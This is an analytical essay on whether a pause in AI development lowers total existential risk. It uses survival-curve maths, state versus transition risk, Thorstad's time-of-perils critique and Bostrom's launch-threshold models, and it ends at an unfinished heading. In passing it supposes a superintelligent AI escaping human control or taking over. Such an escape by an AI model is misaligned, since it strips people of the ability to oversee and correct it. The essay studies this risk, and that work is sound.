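# Does Postponing an AI Catastrophe Reduce the Total Risk?

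## What does it mean to delay a catastrophe without becoming secure?

Many proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safer would slow it temporarily. Governments or companies would stop training more capable systems, or keep finished ones out of use, and resume some years later. After a ten-year pause, humanity may be safer overall, or it may face the same danger ten years later. Whether the pause makes humanity safer depends on what changes during it and on what "safer" means, because the word covers several quantities that don't always change together.

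Restraint is any measure that slows or stops the development or deployment of advanced AI, from a treaty against large training runs to one company's decision to start its next run late. There was a good deal of restraint in the autumn of 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, and on 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

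People worry most about an existential catastrophe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define in *Existential Risk and Growth* as immediate human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. AI might cause one if people lost control of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, or if somebody used AI to build a weapon that killed everyone.

### Adding up danger over time

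Comparing a world that pauses with one that doesn't requires a way to add up danger over the years. Actuaries do this for individual people with mortality tables, and Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, tried the same simple tools on the human species. He concluded that nobody knows enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity, so any numbers put into the formulas are illustrations.

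The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is 1% a year, then seen from today, the chance that the catastrophe will strike in exactly the hundredth year is only about 0.37%, because it will probably have struck already. If it hasn't, the chance of catastrophe that year is still 1%.

Write δ for the hazard rate and S(t) for the probability of surviving until time t. Over a very short interval ds the chance of getting through is 1 − δ ds. Getting through a long period means getting through every short interval in it, so the chances multiply, and a product of very many factors that each lie just below 1 comes out as e (about 2.718) raised to minus the sum of the small risks. Hence:

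S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral is just that sum, the hazard rate added up over all the years from now until t. For a rate of 1% a year over a century:

0.01 × 100 = 1

S(100) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37

At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting the century. If the same danger begins ten years late, with no risk in the meantime, the hazard rate summed over the century falls from 1 to 0.9, and the chance of lasting the century rises to about 41%. But if the rate then stays at 1% forever, the sum grows without limit, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is zero with or without the delay.

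Total risk is the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, rather than that it happens by some date. It equals 1 minus the value that S(t) approaches as t grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the probability of long-run survival is above zero if and only if the hazard rate summed over all future time is finite.

### Why a low hazard rate is not enough

A constant hazard rate, however small, fails that test. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security?*, an essay on the EA Forum, reproduces the passage. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% a century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average before succumbing. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth in each successive century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), it would have a better than 90% chance of never succumbing. The formula gives nearly the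 same figure, since the risks in Ord's series add up to 10% and exp(−0.1) is about 0.905.

The hazard rate also has to fall fast enough. If the risk is 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the rate approaches zero. But the sum of these risks grows without limit, so the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

The sum would take something like 10⁴³ centuries to reach 1, though, and the stars will have burnt out long before then. In practice, security requires only that the sum stay small for as long as humanity could possibly last, not that it stay finite over infinite time. *What is existential security?* makes this point against Ord's apparent insistence that risk must keep falling. If some outer limit, such as the death of the last stars, lies a trillion years off, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would give a total risk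 of only about 1%. A constant risk is therefore acceptable if it is extremely low, but nobody has suggested that a world holding advanced AI in check by treaty would come anywhere near that level.

In a secure state, the hazard rate falls towards zero and stays there, so that the sum remains finite and the total risk stops climbing towards 100%. Ord calls this "existential security", a place where risk "is low and stays low". To get there, he says, humanity has to extract itself from immediate danger, which lowers the risk over the next few decades, and set up lasting safeguards, which lower the risk after that. A ten-year halt on AI clearly helps with the first task, since it reduces risk in the coming decade, but it lowers the total only if the same amount of risk does not return afterwards.

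It is an open question whether humanity can ever reach a secure state. Many writers believe that we are in a "time of perils", a period of high danger that will end if we survive it. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that they mostly assert this without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept his objection and defend the belief using a model of economic growth. The belief matters to any argument about delay because, if the hazard rate never falls, the total risk is 100% under any AI policy, fast or slow. Anyone who argues that a pause lowers the total risk is therefore also assuming, usually without saying so, that some route to safety exists.

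### State risk and transition risk

Summing the hazard rate treats all danger as accumulating gradually. Some danger does, but some arrives all at once.

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Asteroids are the standard example. Until somebody learns to deflect them, each additional year adds to the total chance that a large one hits the Earth. The yearly risk is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that all natural hazards together have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in a given year, or less than one in 8,700 over a century.

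A transition risk comes from making a change, no matter when people make it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the slides for a talk on their paper, give the example of a frontier virology laboratory, where the danger comes from doing the experiment. The researchers avoid that danger if they never do the experiment, but postponing it for a year does not in itself make it safer.

AI can pose both state risks and transition risks. If models that can guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen are widely available while vaccines and detection lag behind, the danger is a state risk, because each year that passes gives someone another chance to use the models this way. Launching a superintelligent system is the standard example of a transition risk, because the outcome depends on whether its makers have got its goals and controls right by then.

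The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state risk and step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014), although a few uses are older. Bostrom's term "step risk" is now less common than "transition risk". The entry's references include chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and chapter 7 of *The Precipice*.

State risks and transition risks seem to call for opposite attitudes. In an interview with Ord, Fitch said that people need to deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. Speed clearly helps with state risks, because each year of exposure adds to the total risk. The case for patience with transition risks is weaker. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing them, because the passage of time does nothing by itself.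 Patience helps if someone uses the time to make the transition less dangerous.

The entry then concludes that most existential risk must come from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, man-made risks tend to be transition risks, and man-made risks are far larger. That seems too quick. Nuclear weapons were the first danger of this size that humanity made for itself, as Ord says in the interview, and much of their danger accumulates each year as long as the arsenals exist and governments quarrel.

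Sandberg plots both kinds of risk on one graph, with the probability of survival on a logarithmic scale. A constant state risk appears as a straight line sloping downwards, with the hazard rate setting the slope. A transition risk appears as a sudden vertical drop. If a launch carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, the probability of survival just after it is 0.8 times what it was just before. The timing of the drop doesn't change the probability of surviving into the far future, as long as the size of the drop and the slope after it stay the same. Sandberg adds that the date matters if it affects either of them, for instance because computing power has accumulated in the meantime.

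The size of that drop is the risk at launch, meaning the chance that deploying superintelligent AI on a given date causes the catastrophe. A pure postponement moves the drop to the right but leaves the risk at launch the same as it would have been without the delay. Almost no real delay would be a pure postponement, because researchers would keep working and institutions would change, for better or worse. The idea is still useful as a baseline for measuring how a real delay changes the risk at launch.

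For AI, the label "transition" is partly a modelling choice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of small advances and deployments across the economy rather than a single launch. He models a single launch because it makes the structure easier to see, and he expects his main points to hold for a gradual process too. They probably do, but the more gradual the process, the more it resembles a state risk, with some chance of disaster in every month it lasts, and the more it matters how long it takes.

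### Three meanings of "reducing risk"

Someone who says that a pause would reduce the risk from AI may mean that it lowers the total risk, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens. On a graph of survival against time, this depends on the level where the curve finally settles. They may mean only that the catastrophe becomes less likely by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035, which depends on the height of the curve at that date. Or they may mean that a pause reduces expected life-years lost, which are the years of life the catastrophe would take multiplied by the chance that it happens. This depends on the area under the curve, which, as Sandberg points out, gives life expectancy.

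A pure postponement shows the difference. Suppose that launching superintelligent AI carries a 20% risk whatever the date, that a successful launch brings a secure state with negligible risk, and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone alive in 2027 has exactly forty more years to live. The launch happens in 2027 without restraint and in 2037 with a ten-year halt.

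| | Launch in 2027 | Launch in 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the catastrophe ever happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it happens by the end of 2035 | 20% | 0% |
| Expected years of life lost to it, per person | 8 | 6 |

The last row is 20% of forty years without the halt and 20% of the remaining thirty with it. The halt removes the danger up to 2035. It gives each person two more years of life in expectation, which is a very large benefit across eight billion people, but it does not change the chance that humanity comes to an end.

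Writers on AI risk focus on different rows of the table. Ord cares about the top one and says that security is ultimately a matter of cutting total existential risk by as many percentage points as possible. Bostrom's 2026 paper belongs with the bottom row, since it measures success by the life expectancy of people alive now. But it also counts the years that a successful launch might add to their lives, which the table leaves out and which can turn a delay into a loss. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, but they acknowledge in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

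## When does a delay leave the total risk unchanged?

Anyone sceptical of temporary pauses can start from the top row of that table, where a ten-year halt left the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The reasoning takes three premises and a conclusion:

1. Restraint ends at some point.
2. No catastrophe happens while restraint lasts.
3. When restraint ends, the world faces the same danger as it would have faced without restraint.
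4. Therefore restraint does not change the chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a pause lowers the total risk has to reject one of them. A commenter on the EA Forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would be useful only if people used it to build governance that lowers the risk after the pause ends. Such governance would make premise 3 false.

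People who say a delay gives safety researchers time also reject premise 3, because they expect a smaller danger at the end of the wait. So do people who say a delay shortens the dangerous period, which runs from the arrival of AI able to cause a catastrophe until either the catastrophe or a secure state. People who hope to keep restraint in place until humanity has found lasting safety reject premise 1, at least if it means that restraint simply lapses on some date. Critics of premise 2 think waiting is itself dangerous, so a delay that changes nothing else increases the total risk. Some people accept the whole argument and still want the delay, because it gives people alive now more years of life.

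Premise 3 can also fail in a way that makes delay increase the risk. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that measures that delay a failure may make it worse, because the damage an AI system can do grows in the meantime. If the damage grows in proportion to the delay and a failure stays about as likely, the expected damage goes up. This can't apply directly to an existential catastrophe, which is already as bad as it can be. But an accident that humanity would have survived in 2030 might be one it doesn't survive several generations of AI later.

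### A single launch

Suppose that superintelligent AI arrives in one launch and that a successful launch brings a secure state. Write p for the risk at launch, T for the length of the delay in years, and b for the background hazard, the yearly risk that humanity runs while it holds advanced AI back (from nuclear war or engineered pandemics, say). To avoid catastrophe, humanity has to get through the wait and then through the launch, so the chances multiply:

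total risk = 1 − e^(−bT) × (1 − p)

The total here counts a catastrophe from any source. For a delay of ten years the formula gives:

| | Chance of getting through the wait | Risk at launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Delay, and waiting is perfectly safe | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Delay, background hazard 0.1% a year | 99.0% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Delay, background hazard 0.1% a year, safer launch | 99.0% | 10% | 10.9% |

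The second row is the pure postponement that the premises describe. In the third row, humanity may destroy itself by some means other than AI during the delay, which raises the total risk by 0.8 percentage points. This possibility also lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.8%, so anyone who counted only AI catastrophes would wrongly conclude that the delay had made humanity safer.

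Rendall (2024) notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that the Stern Review on the economics of climate change put the yearly chance of extinction at 0.1%, the background hazard used here. He adds that Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the figure in the third row would be 20.1%.

By the same formula, the total stays at exactly 20% if the risk at launch falls to 1 − 0.8 × e^(bT), which is 19.2% for a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and any further fall lowers the total. If the background hazard were 1% a year, the risk at launch would have to fall to 11.6% to offset the delay. So when the background hazard is low, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, and a small improvement in safety is enough to defeat it.

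There may be more than one dangerous step. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technology, every risky experiment carries its own chance of disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in such a model, changing the dates of the experiments doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, and only giving up the most advanced experiments altogether lowers it. So a pause is also a pure postponement if every planned experiment goes ahead afterward.

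### When nobody learns anything during the wait

The single-launch example treats AI as a pure transition risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that faces both kinds of risk. An AI model of a given capability adds danger for every month it stays in use, and advancing to a more capable one adds danger per unit of capability gained. Safety researchers' accumulated knowledge scales down both dangers.

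If a pause produces no safety progress, the risk from advancing depends on how far the laboratory goes and not on how fast, as the sceptic says. But the risk from use increases, because a pause of δ months adds δ times the monthly hazard of the model already in use.

Gan uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgements, and Gan calls the result a scenario rather than an estimate. Suppose a rule caps the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, which lengthens this period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

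A pause can change the total risk even if nobody learns anything during it. The laboratory's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it then moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends fewer months in them. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts in month 12.8 leaves the total risk unchanged, and a later one raises it. These results assume, as Gan notes, that moving faster raises the danger per month only in proportion to the speed. If the danger rises faster than the speed, the rush after the pause could add risk.

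Learning during a slowdown does not always lower the total risk either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a case in which AI systems in use are equally dangerous at every level of capability, advancing to a higher level adds no danger of its own, and safety researchers learn at a steady rate whatever the pace of development. Slower development then increases the total risk, because researchers know the same amount on any given date under either schedule, and the slower schedule only adds months of exposure at the end. Knowledge gained during a delay lowers the total risk when it comes before the most dangerous period.

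### A danger that comes back every year

Now suppose that the risk continues no matter how many launches go well. Advanced AI exists, someone could misuse it or lose control of it in any year, and the hazard rate stays at 1% a year forever. Life expectancy at a constant hazard rate is one divided by the rate, so humanity can expect to last 100 years. Adding ten perfectly safe years at the start shifts the whole survival curve ten years later, so humanity can expect to last 110 years.

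The delay multiplies the chance of surviving to any later year by e^0.1, or about 1.105, but that chance still shrinks towards zero. After a thousand years it is 0.0045% without the delay and 0.0050% with it. The total risk is therefore 100% in both cases. Even a world with ten safe years in every twenty would last about 205 years on average, but catastrophe would still be certain.

So a safe decade adds one decade to humanity's expected survival. David Thorstad, the philosopher whose objection to the "time of perils" came up earlier, derived a general version of this result, which has a surprising implication for high risks.

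### Why a high risk does not make a reprieve more valuable

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, was arguing against people who hold both that the existential risk this century is very high, about 20%, and that reducing it is therefore astronomically important. He starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity gets through it. The expected value of the future is then:

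V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves every later century as dangerous as before. Humanity's chance of getting through this century goes up by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, and those add up to v/r. Hence:

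gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk adds half a century to the value of the future, whether the risk per century is high or low. When the risk is high, halving it removes more risk, but there is also less of a future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. The value rises from 4 to 4.5 centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and from 49 to 49.5 if it is 2%.

This result applies to any delay that lowers the risk now but lets it return to its old level later. Making this century perfectly safe would be worth one century, and making the next N centuries perfectly safe would be worth N. By the same reasoning, the safe decade above would be worth ten years.

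Lasting improvements do better, though not by as much as one might guess. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% in every century from now on would raise the value of the future from 4 centuries to 9. Thorstad finds that if each century is worth more than the last, the gain does depend on the risk, but a higher risk makes the action less valuable, which counts against his opponents.

### The assumption that lets a reprieve matter

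The result no longer holds if humanity is in a "time of perils" and the danger will end. Let the dangerous phase last N centuries with risk r in each, and let the risk afterwards be r_low. Write V_safe for the value of the future once the danger has passed, which the formula above gives as v(1 − r_low)/r_low. The same action, a cut of f in this century's risk, is then worth:

gain = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

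The first part never exceeds f × v. The second is where a very large value can come from. The action adds f × r to the chance of surviving this century, humanity must still get through the other N − 1 dangerous ones, and V_safe is the prize at the end. With r at 20% and a cut of one tenth, Thorstad gets these gains, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
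|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The large numbers require a short period of danger and a very safe world afterwards. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive it, and the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century at all three levels of later risk in the table.

The single launch is the extreme case of a time of perils, because all the danger occurs in one event and then ends. If the danger continued unchanged after the launch, lowering the risk at launch from 20% to 10% would add only a modest number of years.

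Thorstad doubts that the assumption holds. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so by their reasoning the risk should rise. He considers three reasons to expect it to fall, one of which is that humanity will grow wiser. He finds this short on detail and tries to put a limit on what it could achieve. Several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so existential risk would be at most about twenty times as important to a government of all humanity as it is to theirs. He thinks the risk would have to fall by a factor orders of magnitude larger than that.

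Another reason is economic, and Thorstad rates it among the best. Richer societies can afford to spend more on safety, so the risk may rise with growth and later fall. He objected that an early version of Aschenbrenner's model treated consumption as the source of the danger, although the fear is about technology, and that it assumed society divides its resources optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives his criticism. The last reason is that humanity will settle other planets. That would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had already taken the Earth.

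Thorstad leaves out the reason for believing in a time of perils that matters most for a delay in AI. In a footnote, he mentions the idea that AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, but says the question is too large for the paper. Harris (2023) condensed the paper for the EA Forum in *Summary*, where a commenter called Larks objected that most people who believe in a time of perils do so because of advanced AI, and that Thorstad had therefore answered the weaker arguments and skipped the strongest. Another commenter, titotal, at first defended the omission, arguing that the idea of a well-behaved, godlike AI that fixes everything for good is unproven and would take a lot of argument to refute, but later agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

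Wei Dai, in the same discussion, gave a reason that doesn't depend on a godlike AI. Eventually civilisation will have invented nearly everything that physics allows. After that, no unexpected technologies will appear, and civilisation can build defences against all the dangers it knows. A constant risk of 10% per century would then require a threat with no practical defence, and he put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

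Rendall argues that it is a mistake to put a single constant rate into the formula, because part of the danger is transition risk, which need not recur, and because nobody knows the rate. Suppose Stern's 0.1% a year and a rate ten times lower seem equally credible. The chance of lasting 5,000 years is about 0.7% at Stern's rate and 61% at the lower one, for an average of 31%. Over long periods, nearly all of the average chance of survival comes from the lower rate. Rendall thinks there could reasonably be a 5 to 10% chance that something, such as a benign superintelligence or a development nobody has foreseen, will secure humanity's long-term survival.

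When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, he said it was his subjective judgement. But Thorstad's own table shows that the argument needs little confidence. If there is a 5% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01%, and a 95% chance that the danger never ends, the cut in risk is worth about 8 centuries instead of 0.1. If the risk afterwards is 0.1%, the figure is 0.9. Rendall's reply therefore seems right, but the value of the cut depends on how low the later risk would be, which is harder to guess than whether the danger will end. A route to safety makes it valuable to lower the risk at launch, but a delay that leaves that risk unchanged still has no effect on the chance of surviving the dangerous period.

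### A lower risk by 2040

Estimates of existential risk usually cover the period up to a particular date. Ord puts the risk at one in six by 2100, and the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. As the halt until 2037 showed, such an estimate falls whenever the danger is delayed past that date.

Suppose the risk at launch is 20% and the launch is equally likely to come in any year from 2030 to 2049. Half of those years fall before 2040, so the chance of catastrophe before 2040 is 10%. If every possible launch date is pushed five years later, only a quarter of them fall before 2040, and that chance drops to 5%. An advocate could truthfully say that the delay had halved the risk by 2040, but the total risk would still be 20%.

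The two measures can differ enormously when risks are small and periods are long. Thorstad's later paper *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) discusses errors in this kind of calculation, including the neglect of cumulative risk. A reply, *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, gives an example of this error. If the risk of extinction is 0.001% per thousand years, the danger before 2040 is negligible, but humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is only about 0.0045%.

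Gan's papers avoid the problem by estimating the probability of catastrophe before AI outperforms the top human experts, rather than before a fixed date. The estimate covers that whole period whether it lasts 18 months or 69 months, so a slowdown can't lower the probability just by moving some of the danger past a cutoff date.

### Surviving the wait

If a ten-year pause ends and nothing bad has happened, people have reason to revise their estimate of how dangerous the world is, but this doesn't show that the pause made the world safer.

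A person might begin a decade thinking it equally likely that the hazard rate is 5% a year and that it is 0.1% a year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 61% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. After ten such years, the person should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 38%, which reduces their expected hazard rate from 2.55% a year to about 1.96%. But the actual rate did not change during the decade. If it is 5%, the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 39%, the same as it was for the previous ten.

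The quiet decade is evidence only about dangers that were present during it. If governments kept superintelligent AI from being built, ten years without a catastrophe suggest that the background hazard is low but provide almost no evidence about the risk of launching such AI, because none was launched. Rendall cites Talbot Page's remark that for some suspected dangers there is only one trial, and the catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false. If superintelligent AI built with the methods available before the delay would escape human control, it would still do so ten years later unless somebody had used those years to change the methods.

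## Is a delay worth having for people alive now if the danger never shrinks?

People alive now may still want a pure postponement. The ten-year halt in the first example raised each person's life expectancy by two years, but that calculation left out the possible benefits of a successful launch. If superintelligent AI cured the diseases of old age, anyone who died during the halt would miss the cure.

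The answer also depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. Most arguments for a delay that doesn't reduce the danger rely on the person-affecting view.

### Five more years

The simplest argument for a delay is that more life is better than less. If AI is going to kill everyone ten years from now, a five-year pause gives them fifteen years instead of ten. People would want to delay an asteroid impact by five years even if they couldn't prevent it.

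Unlike delaying an asteroid, delaying AI also postpones benefits. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster development mainly because he expects it to help billions of people alive today through quicker medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. On his view, a pause has drawbacks as well as benefits for people alive now. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day worldwide, or about 620 million over a ten-year pause. Superintelligent AI might have saved many of them, though not all.

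Which effect is larger depends on the risk at launch. If a launch had a 70% chance of killing everyone and waiting never lowered that figure, most people who cared only about the living would presumably never launch. In a 2025 online debate about pausing, one participant guessed that common-sense morality, applied to people now alive, would favor indefinite delay once expected deaths reached between 5% and 20% of the population. They were quite unsure of the range and thought ordinary people, being averse to risk, might set the threshold much lower. No survey supports this intuition, but one can calculate what someone would have to believe to share it.

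### Launching now or never

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and starts with a choice between launching superintelligent AI immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it people have 40 more years to live on average, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People could then expect to live roughly another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

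Write L for remaining life expectancy without superintelligent AI, M for life expectancy after a successful launch, and p for the risk at launch. Never launching gives people L years. Launching now gives them (1 − p) × M years on average, because a failed launch kills them at once. Launching therefore gives more years whenever:

p < 1 − L/M

With L at 40 and M at 1,400, the threshold is about 97%. At 97% risk, the remaining 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives people an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have without the launch.

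Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous heart operation. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, but someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas a patient who declines surgery still has the disease. Everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine, so in his view both building superintelligence and not building it are risky.

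The threshold depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch. Bostrom also considers a success that raises remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat, which gives a threshold of 33%. If success adds no years, the threshold is zero, and any risk makes launching worse than not launching.

### Launching later at the same risk

Now let the launch happen after a delay of T years, with the risk still at p. Bostrom assumes that until the launch people die at a steady rate of 1/L a year. The chance that a given person is still alive to see the launch is then e^(−T/L), and the expected number of years left to that person today is:

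expected years = [1 − e^(−T/L)] × L + e^(−T/L) × (1 − p) × M

This is a weighted average of L, the expected years if no launch ever happens, and (1 − p) × M, the expected years if it happens now. A longer delay shifts weight toward L. So delay increases expected years only if L is greater than (1 − p) × M, which means p must be above 1 − L/M.

With a 20% risk at launch and a ten-year delay, the weights are 22% and 78%, and the results are:

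| Life expectancy after success | Threshold | Expected years, launch now | Expected years, launch in ten years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 1,120 | 881 | −239 |
| 60 years | 33% | 48 | 46.2 | −1.8 |
| 40 years | 0% | 32 | 33.8 | +1.8 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier example, in which a successful launch did not change anyone's lifespan. The gain in that example was two years because everyone was certain to survive the halt. In this row it is 1.8 years because some people die during the halt.

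In this model, a delay that doesn't reduce the danger is worth having exactly when a permanent ban would be. If a ten-year delay makes people better off, a twenty-year delay is better still, and never launching is best. If a permanent ban would make people worse off, so would a delay of any length, even a week. The model therefore doesn't support waiting a few more safe years and then launching despite the risk. Bostrom's recommendations of moderate delays come from versions in which the risk at launch falls while people wait.

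### The old and the young

The match between a delay and a ban comes from assuming a constant death rate, but real death rates vary with age. At 1/40 a year, 22% of people would die during a ten-year wait. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 8% would, because most people alive are too young to be likely to die soon.

The effect of this is easier to see by adding up what a delay does for people and to them. If the launch is going to fail, the delay gives them the years they live while waiting. If it is going to succeed, those who die while waiting lose the extra years that success would have given them. Hence:

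gain from delay = p × Y − (1 − p) × d × B

Here Y is the average number of years a person lives during the wait, d is the share of people who die during it, and B is the number of years that success adds to the life of each person still alive. When people die at a steady rate of 1/L, Y equals L times d. Both terms then grow in proportion to d, so the length of the delay, whether a week or forever, doesn't affect which is larger.

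With real ages, people live through an average of 9.6 years of a ten-year delay (Y), and 8% die before it ends (d). Suppose that success adds 20 years of life. At a 20% risk, the delay gains people 1.9 years on average and loses them 1.3, so they come out about 0.6 of a year ahead. With the steady death rate, they came out 1.8 years behind. A permanent ban would still leave them 8 years worse off on average than launching now, so a ten-year delay can be worth having even though a ban is not.

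The threshold also varies greatly from person to person. The next table gives the risk at launch above which a ten-year delay adds to expected years of life.

| Who waits | Chance of dying during the wait | Success adds 20 years | Success adds 1,360 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the model's steady rate | 22% | 33% | 97% |
| Everyone, at today's death rate | 8% | 14% | 92% |
| A healthy 25-year-old | 2% | 4% | 73% |
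| A person with five years to live | 100% | 80% | 99.6% |

Most 25-year-olds can expect to be alive in ten years, so they lose little by waiting. A person with five years to live would lose any chance of rejuvenation by waiting that long, and would gain at most five years of life. If both voted purely out of self-interest, they would vote differently over a wide range of risks.

Bostrom finds that prioritarian weighting, which gives extra importance to benefits for people who are worse off, favours an earlier launch. The bottom row shows why, if the worse off are those with the fewest years left. But many old people care about more than their own survival, and an 80-year-old with grandchildren might refuse a gamble that the formula strongly favours.

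Using real ages also creates a problem that does not appear with the steady rate. Suppose a government delays the launch for ten years because the delay benefits everyone then alive. Ten years later, the population has much the same mix of ages and the risk at launch is the same, so the same reasoning supports another ten years. If every government reasons like this, the launch never happens. The people alive at the start then end up with the ban, under which they lose 8 years each in the example above. A government that wanted to give them a single safe decade would have to bind its successors, or persuade them to put the earlier population's interests ahead of those of their own.

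### What a very long life is worth

In all of these figures, a year of life counts the same whether a person lives it next spring or in the thirty-third century. That assumption matters a great deal when the gain is 1,400 years, and people may reasonably reject it in several ways.

People alive now may care less about the distant future. Economists call this pure time preference and model it with a discount rate, which makes each year count a little less than the one before. Bostrom uses a medium rate of 3% and notes that discounting weakens the incentive to rush, because it lowers the value of centuries of extra life, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully.

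They may also be averse to risk. One way to model this is to let the value of a life grow with the square root of its remaining years, so that 160 years are worth twice as much as 40 and not four times as much. On the other side, life after a successful launch might be far better than life now, and Bostrom allows for that by giving the two periods different weights for quality. Applying each assumption separately to the choice between launching now and never launching gives these thresholds:

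| How people value their remaining years | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 97% | 33% |
| Years after success are twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% | 15% |
| Value grows with the square root of years | 83% | 18% |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the 97% figure, which falls to 44%, still a very high chance of killing everybody. Someone who expects to live 1,400 years if the launch succeeds would have to be very impatient, or much more averse to risk than square-root utility implies, for a 20% risk at launch to make a ban worthwhile.

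Risk aversion matters more if the long life is doubtful. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that superintelligent AI, having launched safely, extends life to 1,400 years, and that otherwise it adds nothing. Average life expectancy after success is then 176 years, and the threshold is still 77% for someone who counts every year equally. It drops to 33% for someone who values a life by the square root of its length. People who distrust reasoning that relies on a small chance of an enormous benefit have good grounds for distrusting the 77% figure. Charles Jones's 2024 model of how long to run a risky AI is similarly sensitive. By Bostrom's account, its answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the risk worth taking rises greatly if AI can reduce mortality.

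Risk aversion weakens the equivalence between a delay and a ban in another way. If the first extra years matter more than later ones, a delay can be worthwhile for the few certain years it adds, even to someone who wants the launch to happen eventually.

The calculation also assumes that only superintelligence can extend life. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from weaker AI, had a 10% chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years without any launch, the value of never launching would rise from 40 years to 176, and the threshold for people who count all years equally would fall from 97% to 87%. At a 50% chance, the threshold would be 49%. Bostrom examines scenarios in which life expectancy rises without advanced AI, but critics have objected that he does not estimate how likely they are. The objection seems fair, because few inputs affect the threshold as much.

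### Killing most people so that a few live very long

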